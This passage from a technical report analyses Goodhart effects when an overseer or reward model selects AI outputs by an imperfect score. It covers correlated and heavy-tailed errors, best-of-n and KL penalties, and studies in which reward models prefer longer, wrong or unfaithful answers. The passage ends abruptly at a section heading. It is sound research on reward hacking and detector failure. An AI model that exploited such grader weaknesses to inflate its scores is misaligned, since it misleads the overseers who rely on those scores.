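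Christian Smith, a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes a more basic objection in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*. He accepts that Bayesian adjustment may work very well for organisations with plenty of data on both their past estimates and the results, but most charitable projects have no such record. GiveWell's case for treating parasitic worms, for example, depends on follow-ups to a single study.

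People then fill the gap by using intuition or treating every possibility as equally likely, but in Smith's view "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution". He calls this a "wrong-way reduction", David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with a simple procedure that requires something nobody has.

How much this matters for a detector depends on what people can check. An overseer who reviews thousands of similar patches can collect the record that Smith asks for, provided later tests catch the flaws she misses. A company choosing among a few new AI models usually has no comparable record. It can still trust high scores less where the detector is less accurate, but it has little basis for a precise correction.

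Ben-Haim also asks where the probability distributions come from, and offers a method that needs no prior for quality. The analyst sets a minimum acceptable quality and picks the candidate that could tolerate the largest error, relative to its typical error, and still meet that minimum. A candidate's robustness is its score minus the minimum, divided by its typical error. If the minimum is 1, a long patch that scores 5 with a typical error of 2 has a robustness of 2. A short patch that scores 3 with a typical error of 0.5 has a robustness of 4, so the analyst picks the short patch.

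If the minimum is 2.5, the long patch has a robustness of 1.25 and the short one has a robustness of 1, so the method picks the long patch. But under the true distributions in this example, the long patch has a 5% chance of meeting that minimum, and the short one has a 41% chance. The method avoids relying on a wrong prior, but it also doesn't use the fact that very good patches are rare.

### Is this Goodhart's law?

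*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that regressional Goodhart isn't Goodhart's law, because the law concerns a measure that stops working once people target it, whereas here an imperfect measure stays imperfect. The normal model largely supports this objection, since each extra point of score predicts 0.2 more points of quality at every level. The correlation between score and quality does fall, from 0.45 in the whole pool to about 0.15 among the top 1%, but only because the top scores are close together. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between measure and goal, which fits this case poorly, and they acknowledge that their categories don't match what Goodhart originally discussed. The pool of short and long patches fits the law better, because its score is a good guide to quality at ordinary levels but a much worse one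 among the high scores that get selected.

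## Detector errors that depend on true quality

A detector's errors often depend on the quality of what it is judging. For example, a patch that hides a shortcut behind confident comments is worse than an honest patch and also easier to overrate. The normal model in the previous section excluded such cases by assuming that quality and error are independent. *When Is Goodhart Catastrophic?* defends this assumption as the natural one for studying regressional Goodhart, because it shows what harm is possible even when error is unrelated to quality. If error can depend on quality, choosing the highest score can be worse than choosing at random, even when every distribution is normal.

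### The slope when errors and quality are correlated

Suppose true quality has standard deviation s, detector error has standard deviation e, and the correlation between them is r. Both still average zero, and they are jointly normal, meaning that any weighted sum of the two is also normal. Their covariance is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, or r·s·e.

The score is the sum of quality and error, so its covariance with quality is the variance of quality plus the covariance of quality and error, which is s² + r·s·e. The variance of the score is s² + e² + 2·r·s·e, because the covariance term appears twice when we square the sum.

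Now split quality into a multiple of the score and a remainder:

V = slope × U + remainder.

If the slope is the covariance divided by the variance of the score, the remainder is uncorrelated with the score. For jointly normal quantities, uncorrelated means independent, so the remainder averages zero at every score. That leaves

average quality at score u = u × (s² + r·s·e) / (s² + e² + 2·r·s·e).

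When r = 0, this is the formula from the previous section. The denominator is a variance and so is positive, so the slope has the same sign as the numerator, s(s + r·e). The slope is negative exactly when r is below −s/e. A correlation can't be lower than −1, so this requires e to be larger than s, meaning the errors vary more than quality does.

The same condition follows from the effect of quality on the score. One more point of quality adds one point to the score directly and changes the average error by r·e/s. The overseer's patches have s = 1 and e = 2, so if r is −0.8, each extra point of quality lowers the error by an average of 1.6 points and the score by an average of 0.6.

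The table gives the average result when she picks the highest-scoring of 100 patches.

| Correlation r | Slope | Winning score | Quality of the winner | Error in its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 4.3 | 0 | 4.3 |
| −0.8 | −0.33 | 3.4 | −1.1 | 4.5 |

At r = −0.5 the two effects cancel, and her pick is on average no better than a random patch. At r = −0.8 it is worse, and it gets worse as the pool grows. Its average quality is −0.7 with 10 patches and −1.4 with 1,000.

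The average error in the winning score hardly changes from row to row. If she knew only that her winners fall about 4.5 points short of their scores, she couldn't tell whether her selection was helping or hurting.

Shrinkage doesn't help if she wrongly assumes that the detector's errors are independent of true quality. At r = −0.8 she would multiply the winning score of 3.4 by 0.2 and expect a quality of 0.7, when the true average is −1.1. With the correct slope she would pick the lowest-scoring patch instead, which has an average quality of 1.1.

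### Why a negative correlation can be harmless

Suppose the overseer's errors have a standard deviation of only 0.5 and r is still −0.8. The slope is now 0.6/0.45, or 1.33. The highest-scoring of 100 patches has, on average, a score of 1.7 and a quality of 2.2, so her scores understate the quality of good patches. To correct the scores, she would have to stretch them away from the average instead of shrinking them toward it.

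Smith and Winkler's theorem on disappointment doesn't apply here because it requires errors to average zero at every level of true quality. The scores are unbiased over the whole pool, but biased for good patches and for bad ones. For example, a patch of quality 2 gets an average error of −0.8.

When errors have half the standard deviation of quality, no value of r makes selection much worse. The correlation between score and quality is lowest at r = −0.5, where it is still 0.87. The highest-scoring of 100 patches then has an average quality of 2.2, compared with 2.5 for a perfect detector.

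Even when the correlation r between error and true quality is −1, the ranking can be perfect. A judge who places every candidate exactly halfway between its true quality and the average makes an error of −V/2, which gives r = −1 but keeps the candidates in the right order. An error of −2V also gives r = −1, but the score is then −V and the ranking is exactly backwards.

So we can learn little about a detector from r alone, and r also changes when someone rescales the scores. Doubling the first judge's scores would remove the errors without changing the ranking. Whether selection helps depends on whether better candidates tend to score higher, which rescaling by a positive factor can't change.

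### What produces each sign

A positive r means the detector exaggerates real differences. For example, a reviewer who finds one bug may distrust the rest of the patch and mark it down more than the bug warrants. Such errors make the scores less accurate but improve the ranking, because the error tends to rise with true quality. The winner at r = 0.5 is therefore better than the winner at r = 0, even though its score is slightly more inflated.

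Many negative correlations come from judges that avoid the ends of the scale. *MAGIC* (2025) reports that an AI grader's essay scores stayed near the mean, while human graders used the full range. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies that found the same tendency in AI judges of summaries and dialogue. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested AI judges on whether passages were relevant to a search query. The judges overrated passages far more often than they underrated them, but mostly by small steps, and they rarely gave an irrelevant passage the top grade. This compression favours the worst candidates but does not necessarily rank them above the best.

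Any scale with a top and a bottom also pushes r down, because a judge can't underrate a candidate that deserves the lowest grade or overrate one that deserves the highest. With only two grades, every mistake either overrates a candidate that deserves the lower grade or underrates one that deserves the higher, so r can't be positive however good the detector is.

#### Sound candidates that look odd

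A detector that recognises good answers only in familiar forms will reject some that take other forms. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examines a grader that accepts an answer only if it matches a reference answer exactly. The grader rejected 48 of 115 correct answers, often because they were paraphrases, and accepted none of 26 wrong ones.

We can put these counts into the model by giving correct answers a quality of 1 and wrong answers 0, and scoring a pass as 1 and a rejection as 0. Quality then has a standard deviation of 0.39, error has a standard deviation of 0.47, and their correlation r is −0.34. Because error varies more than quality, selection could do harm, but only if r were below −0.82. All 67 answers that pass are correct, compared with 65% of those that fail. This difference of 35 percentage points equals the slope from the formula, which also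 holds for pass-or-fail scores.

For a filter of this kind, the slope is negative only when flawed candidates pass more often than sound ones, which means a likelihood ratio below 1. The exact-match grader rejects some good answers, but its likelihood ratio is far above 1.

The detector's errors can still mislead someone who uses it to compare methods. The study looked at rules that assign confidence to answers. Each correct answer that the detector rejects favours whichever rule was less confident in it. These one-sided errors were enough to reverse a comparison between rules.

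#### Flaws that raise apparent quality

The dangerous case is a flaw that raises the score. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat. A reward model gave 4.48 to the correct one, which mentions quantum superposition, and 4.47 to a copy that says "entanglement" instead. It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer. The error lowered the score by 0.01 and the extra words raised it by 0.19, so picking the highest score selects a wrong answer.

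Their benchmark tests this by writing each right and wrong answer in three styles, from concise to long and formatted. Skywork-Reward, a leading reward model at the time, preferred the right answer in 70.1% of comparisons overall. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, it preferred the right answer in only 46.6%, worse than chance. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which still uses the benchmark, points out that a reward model that judged content would do well on every combination of styles.

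These results show that style can outweigh correctness, but the benchmark's designers chose which answers got the better style. In an ordinary pool, the sign of the slope would also depend on how often wrong answers are more elaborate than right ones. If the longer answers were usually right, the same bias towards length would produce a positive r.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models favoured vague answers and jargon more than people did. The researchers rewrote answers to add features such as these, then compared the models' preferences with people's. Vagueness is a defect in an answer to a scientific question, so the models were raising scores for a feature that made the answer worse.

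Another example comes from *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), which gave AI models questions containing a cue that could sway their answers. A response counts as faithful if it states that the cue influenced the answer. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then scored pairs of responses that gave the same answer. It favoured the unfaithful response between 63% and 71% of the time, depending on which model had written the pair. Choosing the shorter response did worse, selecting the unfaithful one 69% to 82% of the time.

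If faithfulness is all that matters, this is a negative slope, because the detector picks the unfaithful member of a pair more often than the half of the time expected by chance. But both members of each pair give the same answer. In a pool where answers also differ in correctness, the same detector could improve overall quality while making the survivors' stated reasoning less faithful.

A single bad candidate with a high score is weaker evidence. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a long, wrong answer to a mathematics problem that a reward model placed at the 99.8th percentile. It suggests that reward models mistake length for quality more when they choose from many answers, because more elaborate answers become available. That may be right, but independent errors would also produce some cases like this. In the overseer's original pool, a patch at that percentile is worse than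 average about 7.5% of the time.

### Dependence that the correlation misses

Errors can depend on true quality even when their correlation with it, r, is zero, because r measures only straight-line relationships. Suppose the overseer judges very good and very bad patches perfectly, but her errors have a standard deviation of 2 on patches within one point of average quality. If her errors average zero at every level of quality, r is zero even though the spread of her errors depends on quality.

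If she keeps only patches that score above 2, she keeps about 14% of them, with an average quality of 0.57. Raising the threshold to 4 leaves 1.8% and lowers the average quality to 0.32. Nearly all the patches that score above 4 are ordinary ones with large errors, because a patch she judges accurately needs a true quality above 4 to score that high.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that raising the threshold can make the average quality of the survivors fall without limit. In their construction, the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, but extreme errors are more common for worse candidates. Neither the correlation nor the size of the errors reveals the problem, because the errors depend on quality only in the tails of their distribution.

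### Quality rises while the scores stop ranking the survivors

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study jointly normal quality and error as the threshold rises without limit. They write this report's U = V + X as M = G + ξ. They show that if quality varies more than error, the average quality of the survivors keeps growing in proportion to the threshold, with the slope derived above. They also show that the correlation between score and quality among the survivors falls to zero at every value of r. They call the combination benign Goodhart because the correlation disappears while average quality still improves.

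Their condition for the first result, that s is larger than e, is stricter than necessary. It guarantees a positive slope because s + r·e is then positive for every possible r. But the slope is positive whenever r is above −s/e, so quality also grows in the overseer's original pool, where r is zero and her errors vary twice as much as quality.

The table follows both results as she keeps a smaller share of a very large pool, with s = 1 and e = 2.

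| Share kept | Average quality, r = 0 | Correlation among survivors, r = 0 | Average quality, r = 0.5 | Correlation among survivors, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.20 | 1.33 | 0.43 |
| 1% | 1.19 | 0.15 | 2.01 | 0.34 |
| 0.1% | 1.51 | 0.13 | 2.55 | 0.29 |
| One in a million | 2.21 | 0.09 | 3.74 | 0.21 |

Both results follow from splitting quality into slope × score plus a remainder. A higher threshold raises the average score of the survivors, and average quality rises with it because the slope stays the same. Selection reduces the spread of the scores, because the normal tail falls so steeply that most survivors score just above the threshold. The remainder keeps its full spread because it is independent of the score.

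At r = 0, scores have a standard deviation of 2.24 in the whole pool and 0.70 among the top 1%. With a slope of 0.2, score differences within the top 1% account for a standard deviation of 0.14 in quality, while the variation in quality that scores don't predict has a standard deviation of 0.89.

The same argument applies to a negative slope, with the sign reversed. At r = −0.8, the figures are the negatives of those for r = 0. The correlation among survivors still approaches zero, but their average quality falls with every increase in the threshold.

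Ranking the survivors by score still helps. If the overseer keeps the top 100 of 10,000 patches with r = 0, their average quality is 1.19, and the highest-scoring one averages 1.72. Choosing from the same 100 patches with a perfect detector would raise quality from 1.19 to about 3.5, and choosing by score achieves less than a quarter of that improvement.

The ranking deteriorates faster when the errors are larger. For independent normal errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe the decline as extremely slow and call it a very weak form of Goodhart's law. By their rule of thumb, if errors vary a quarter as much as quality, the correlation between score and quality holds up until selection keeps only about 1 candidate in 3,000. It is then still 0.70, down from 0.97 in the whole pool. With the overseer's larger errors, the correlation falls by more than half by the time she keeps 10% of candidates.

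#### A fixed threshold and a fixed share

Majka and El-Mhamdi also conclude that a negative correlation raises the survivors' expected quality. This seems to conflict with the table above, where a negative r made the winners worse. The results differ partly because their conclusion assumes errors smaller than the differences in quality, and partly because they compare detectors at the same threshold, which can be much stricter for one detector than for another.

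Suppose true quality has standard deviation s = 1, the detector's error has standard deviation e = 0.5, and we keep every candidate that scores above 2. The candidates we keep have an average quality of 2.9 when the correlation r between error and quality is −0.8, and 2.0 when r is zero. In this example, the difference comes entirely from stricter selection. The negative correlation narrows the spread of scores, so only about 1 candidate in 700 passes, compared with 1 in 27 when r is zero. If each detector picks the best of 100 candidates instead, the winner's average quality is 2.2 in both cases.

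### What a correlation over the whole pool leaves out

People who validate a detector usually compare its scores with trusted judgements over a broad range of candidates. The correlation they find depends on how much the candidates vary in quality as well as on the detector. Suppose the overseer's scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2. Their correlation with quality is 0.45 when quality has a standard deviation of 1. If she tests herself on more varied patches, whose quality has a standard deviation of 4, the correlation rises to 0.89, even though she is no better at telling two good patches apart.

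*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) raises this problem for AI judges of search systems. Researchers often report that a judge ranks a large set of systems much as people do, but adding systems of widely varying quality can raise that agreement even if the judge can't tell the best ones apart. The paper cites Clarke and Dietz, who found that AI assessments did not reliably identify the best systems. A more relevant test would compare the detector with trusted judgements on candidates that have already passed the filter.

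Agreement over the whole pool is also weak evidence about whether the errors depend on quality. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) had five AI judges rank nine AI systems and compared the results with a ranking from human votes. The best two judges ordered 2 of the 36 pairs differently from people, and the worst ordered 15 differently. Every judge's level of agreement was consistent with disagreements that fell at random. The errors may still have been systematic, but nine systems were too few to tell from the ranking alone.

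Even in a very large pool, a high correlation between measured and true quality guarantees a good selection only under assumptions like normality. In the normal model, a correlation of 0.8 means the winner achieves 80% of the gain from a perfect detector. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated 100,000 versions of a recommendation algorithm, using a measure of user satisfaction that underestimated how easily past recommendations would shape users' tastes. Measured and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the highest measured satisfaction, 61,099, had a true satisfaction of only 986. The best version had a true satisfaction of 56,539.

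They warn that such a simple simulation is not compelling evidence about real systems. They suspect that a heavy tail of extreme errors caused the failure, and they argue that a correlation between a measure and a goal is not a strong argument that maximising the measure is safe.

The correlation is even less informative once training can produce candidates unlike those in the original pool. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes a traffic simulation in which higher average speed was correlated with shorter commutes under ordinary driving. A policy that exploited the speed measure nevertheless did worse on the true goal than typical human drivers. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train against the worst measure that would have the same correlation with the goal. Their method had better worst-case results than an existing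 method that optimises a single fixed measure.

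## Whether stricter selection helps: the tails of the errors

When quality and error are jointly normal, each extra point of score predicts the same change in quality at every level, so stricter selection either always helps or always hurts. With many real detectors, however, stricter selection helps up to a point and then starts to do harm. One possible cause is that very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution.

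### Light and heavy tails

Suppose the overseer's errors are independent of quality, average zero and have a standard deviation of 2, but could come from any of three distributions. The first is normal. The second has exponential tails, so each extra point makes an error about half as common. The third is a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tails follow a power law, so doubling the size of a large error makes it about eight times rarer.

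| Error above | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 1 in 44 | 1 in 34 | 1 in 49 |
| 8 points | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 570 | 1 in 320 |
| 16 points | 1 in 1.6 quadrillion | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 2,500 |

The three distributions are nearly the same at two standard deviations, and a test on 100 patches would often fail to tell them apart. At eight standard deviations, the power law still produces an error that large in one of every 2,500 patches, while the normal distribution practically never does.

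*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, so that the chance multiplied by e^(tx) grows without limit for every positive t. By this definition, the power law is heavy-tailed and the other two are light-tailed.

### What an extreme score means

Suppose a patch scores 12, and true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The patch could be very good, or the overseer could have made a very large error. Which is more likely depends on whether quality or error more often reaches values that large.

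With normal errors, the most likely explanation for a score of 12 is again a compromise, with a quality of 2.4 and an error of 9.6. This is 37 times as likely as an average patch with an error of 12. With power-law errors, an error of 12 is only slightly rarer than one of 9.6, so the same compromise is only 13% as likely as the average patch. The score is therefore almost no evidence of quality.

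For normally distributed quality there is an exact rule. Let φ be the density of quality, with a standard deviation of 1, and let c be the threshold. A patch of quality v passes if its error exceeds c − v. Multiplying the share of patches that pass by their average quality gives

∫ v φ(v) P(X > c − v) dv.

For this density, vφ(v) is minus the derivative of φ. Integrating by parts turns the expression into the density of scores at exactly c, so

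average quality of the survivors = density of scores at c / share of scores above c.

The right-hand side is the hazard rate, which measures how quickly survivors drop out as the threshold rises. If raising the threshold by 0.01 points removes 0.8% of the survivors, their average quality is 0.8. The hazard rate keeps rising for normal tails, which get steeper further out, but it is constant for exponential tails and falls towards zero for power laws.

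| Share kept | Average quality, normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 1% | 1.19 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 1.51 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| One in a million | 2.21 | 0.71 | 0.03 |

In all three cases, the correlation between score and quality over the whole pool is 0.45. The power law gives the best result when the overseer keeps 10%, because most of its errors are smaller than those of a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. Its few enormous errors matter only when selection is so strict that most of what the overseer keeps has one of them.

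### Theorems for independent errors

Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of the first and last columns. Their result for heavy tails assumes that error is independent of quality and meets a condition slightly stronger than having a heavy tail. Power laws and log-normal distributions both meet this condition. The result also assumes that quality has a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail than error. Under these assumptions, the average quality of the survivors returns to the pool average as the threshold rises.

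This happens because a heavy tail is almost flat far from the center. At the threshold that one patch in a million passes, a patch of quality 2 is only about 5% more likely to pass than one of quality 0 when errors follow a power law, compared with about 150 times more likely when errors are normal. The patches that pass with power-law errors are therefore close to a random sample of the pool.

Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, although the theorem shows only that selection achieves nothing. Independent errors can't make the survivors worse than average, because a better candidate is always at least as likely to pass as a worse one. In Yudkowsky's ten-action example, the action with the highest estimate could be worse than a random pick only because the errors were larger for the bad actions.

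The opposite theorem requires errors to become rarer with each extra point by a factor that grows without limit, as normal errors do. If quality has a finite mean and no upper bound, the survivors' average quality then grows without limit as selection gets stricter. Neither theorem covers exponential errors. The result holds only in the limit, so average quality can dip before it rises, as it did in the pool of short and long patches.

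Heavy-tailed errors do no lasting harm if quality has an even heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show for power laws that the correlation between score and quality among the survivors then approaches 1 as selection becomes stricter, because the most extreme scores come from exceptional candidates.

#### Limiting the distance from the original pool

Developers who train a model on a detector's scores often penalise it for drifting from its original behaviour. They usually measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions of outputs are identical. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail if scores have a heavy tail, because the model can then reach an average score as high as one likes while the KL divergence stays close to zero.

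With the power-law errors, a model could raise its average score by about 1.5 points if 1% of its outputs scored above 100, with a KL divergence of 0.077. It could get the same increase if 0.01% of its outputs scored above 10,000, with a divergence of only 0.0017. Average quality would hardly change in either case. The theorem shows that such solutions exist but doesn't show that training will find them, and the paper suggests that ordinary training would more likely increase both the score and the divergence.

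### Weak and strong Goodhart

El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish weak Goodhart from strong Goodhart. In the weak form, the correlation between score and quality among the survivors falls to about zero, so further selection is useless. In the strong form, the correlation becomes negative, so further selection is harmful.

Their example of a plateau has quality spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors that are always positive and follow an exponential distribution with rate λ. Once the threshold c is above 1, every candidate needs a positive error to pass, and a candidate of quality v passes with probability e^(−λc) × e^(λv). Raising the threshold changes only the first factor, which is the same for everyone. It removes good and bad candidates in equal proportion, and the survivors' average quality stays at

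1/(1 − e^(−λ)) − 1/λ.

If score and quality have a correlation of 0.9 in the whole pool, λ is 7.15 and the plateau is at 0.86. The filter reaches it when it keeps 14% of the candidates. (These figures use the correct variance for evenly spread quality, 1/12. The formula in the paper's theorem amounts to using 12, which makes the errors 12 times too large.)

If the errors instead follow a power law, average quality rises and then falls as the filter gets stricter. With the exponent from El-Mhamdi and Hoang's illustration, and again a correlation of 0.9, average quality peaks at 0.90 when the filter keeps about 10% of the pool. It drops to 0.78 at 1% and 0.63 at 0.1%, and approaches the pool average of 0.5 as the filter gets stricter still.

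#### How selective is too selective?

From such cases they draw a rule of thumb. If score and quality have a correlation of ρ, it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller share than

√(1/ρ² − 1).

At a correlation of 0.9, this means keeping at least the top 48% (the paper's figure is 49%), and at 0.99, at least the top 14%. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

Few detectors in use could meet that standard, but the rule rests on the strong assumptions that errors are independent of quality and have a much thicker tail than quality does. Even then, it gives only an order-of-magnitude estimate. With the correct variance, quality in the example above peaks at 10% instead of 48%, and at a correlation of 0.99 it peaks at about 3.5% instead of 14%. When quality also follows a power law, but with a thinner tail than the errors, the harm can start much later. In one such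 example, the rule puts the limit at keeping 1 candidate in 256, but the strong effect appears only at around 1 in 4 million. If errors are independent and normal, there is no limit on how strict selection can usefully be.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also tried log-normal errors, with quality again between 0 and 1. In their numerical results, average quality rose, fell and then rose to a new high, though El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that the computation may be unreliable. The theorem on heavy tails covers this case, so any second rise must eventually reverse.

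### When heavy-tailed errors depend on quality

Without independence, the pool average is no longer a floor. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the survivors' quality falls to the lowest possible value, which is how they define strong Goodhart. Quality is never negative and follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Errors are at least η, and worse candidates tend to have larger ones. The chance that a candidate of quality v has an error above x is

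exp(−v(z − 1)), where z = (x/η)^(b−1).

A larger b means a lighter tail. Multiplying this chance by the density of quality, e^(−v), gives e^(−vz), so quality among candidates with errors above x is still exponential, but with mean 1/z. At high thresholds the score is nearly all error, so the survivors' average quality is close to (η/c)^(b−1), which approaches zero as c rises.

Majka and El-Mhamdi emphasise that quality falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. At a threshold of 10η, quality is about 0.01 if b is 3 and about 0.0001 if b is 5. But the share of candidates with errors above x is also 1/z, so the filter keeps 1 candidate in 100 when b is 3 and 1 in 10,000 when b is 5. If both filters kept the same share, their survivors would be about equally bad. As with the negative correlations in the previous section, the comparison at a fixed threshold mostly reflects a difference in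 selection strength.

### The reward-model experiment of 2022

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how true quality changes as selection on a reward model gets stricter. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement and called its output the gold score. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels.

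In the best-of-n experiments, a language model wrote n answers to each prompt and the proxy picked one. The gold score of the chosen answers first rose with n and then fell. The researchers described the curve as

gain in gold score = d(α − βd),

where α and β are fitted constants and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the chosen answers and the original ones. For best-of-n this divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d is 2.4 for 1,000 answers and 3.2 for 60,000. They chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

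In the formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. If the peak came at 100 answers, the gain would reach zero at about 5 million. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

If quality and error are jointly normal, correlated or not, each extra point of score changes expected quality by the same amount, so they can't produce this curve. Independent heavy-tailed errors could make expected quality rise and then fall, but only back to its starting level. The fitted formula eventually falls below that level, although extrapolating that far is speculative.

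Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal Goodhart. A proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better and keep rewarding length where it no longer helps. The error then depends on features of the answer that become common only under strong selection.

The gold model is itself an imperfect substitute for human judges, so the experiment doesn't measure the harm from flaws that the two would judge differently.

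### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two openly available reward models. They had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 short texts and scored them with Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores were approximately normal. A smaller reward model also gave approximately normal scores to 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

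Starling's scores on random tokens gave a less clear result. They had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and one test's result was compatible with either a light or a heavy tail. The researchers also used the Hill estimator, which averages the logarithms of the ratios between the top scores and a cut-off. Its value should stabilize if the tail follows a power law. It was around 0.20 for part of the range, which would correspond to a fifth-power law, but fluctuated elsewhere. The researchers consider the texts written by Llama more relevant, because nobody uses a language model that produces random tokens.

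Sampling can't reveal errors much rarer than 1 in 16,000, so they also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and Llama would practically never have written it. They didn't search every possible sequence, so they can't rule out a heavier tail.

These measurements concern the score U, not the error X. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed score strongly suggests a light-tailed error. But the tail of a score also depends on its scale. Replacing positive scores with their logarithms can turn a heavy tail into a light one without changing the ranking, so best-of-n would still choose the same candidates. We can't tell from the distribution of scores alone whether those candidates are good, because that depends on how quality varies among the highest-scoring candidates.

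If errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, the gold score in the 2022 experiment should have kept rising. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that the errors depend on quality. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

### Recent measurements of best-of-n

The rise and fall also appears when researchers can check answers objectively. *From Curiosity to Caution* had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answer reasoning questions and used a reward model to choose among up to 512 answers.

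| Question set | Peak accuracy | Accuracy with 512 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BBH-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

On BBH-Hard, choosing the most typical of 512 answers instead of the one with the highest reward gave 22.1% accuracy. The language model was therefore producing many correct answers that the reward model scored below wrong ones. If more than 1.7% of the language model's single answers were correct, selecting by highest reward did worse than not selecting, which independent errors can't explain.

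*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, October 2026) shows how this can happen even when the scores of correct answers and of wrong answers are each normally distributed. Best-of-n gives a correct answer only if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Correct answers may score higher on average while the scores of wrong answers vary more. As the number of candidates grows, the difference in spread comes to matter more than the difference in averages.

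Suppose half of all answers are correct. Scores average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5 for wrong answers.

| Number of answers | Chance that the winner is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 65% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 51% |
| 10,000 | 27% |

The highest of n normal scores is very roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. Setting the two maxima equal gives an estimate of when the wrong answers catch up:

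n* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

Here n* is about 90. Yano and colleagues note that n* isn't the exact optimum, and in this example accuracy peaks at around 10 answers. The estimate is also very sensitive to its inputs. If the difference in means were 2 instead of 1.5, n* would be about 3,000.

Quality V is either 1 or 0, and the spread of the error X depends on which. The theorem that light-tailed errors let quality keep rising as selection gets stricter doesn't apply here, because the errors aren't independent of quality and quality has an upper bound.

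To see whether real scores look like this, Yano and colleagues applied six reward models to existing sets of mathematics and programming answers. The data covered 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers per pair. Correct answers scored higher on average, and the scores of wrong answers often had a larger variance, though not for every reward model. Accuracy therefore fell at large n in some settings but kept improving in others.

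*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways true quality can change as selection gets stricter: steady improvement, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, and immediate decline. Yano and colleagues explain which one to expect. Going from one answer to two helps if a correct answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. Whether quality eventually rises or falls depends on whether correct or wrong answers have the heavier upper tail of scores, so a test on pairs of answers can't show whether best-of-1,000 is safe.

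#### Stopping early and distrusting unusual answers

One remedy is to stop sampling answers before accuracy starts to fall. Yano and colleagues fit two normal distributions to the unlabelled scores for a question, treat the group with the higher mean as the correct answers, and stop once n reaches the estimated n*. This saved computation and improved accuracy on questions where ordinary best-of-n got worse with more answers. It did not improve accuracy on questions where more answers helped. The method also assumes that correct answers score higher on average, which nobody can confirm from unlabelled scores.

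*From Curiosity to Caution* instead lowers the scores of unusual answers. The researchers train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. Its predictions tend to be poor for unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from the score. With 512 answers to choose from, this raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1% on GSM8K and from 1.7% to 11.0% on BBH-Hard. On BBH-Hard and MATH-500, choosing by typicality alone, without the reward, gave even higher accuracy.

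*Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses the Hill estimator to measure how heavy the upper tail of the scores is for each prompt, and selects more cautiously when the tail is heavy. Yano and colleagues point out that more sampling can still help with a heavy tail if correct answers dominate it.

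## Visible and hidden flaws: when survivors are enriched for what the detector misses

Many checks return only a pass or a fail, and a check that produces scores becomes pass-or-fail once someone sets a threshold. Each candidate has a pass rate, the probability that it gets through. These pass rates alone determine how the filter changes the mix of candidates, including the share with hidden flaws.

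### The selection identity

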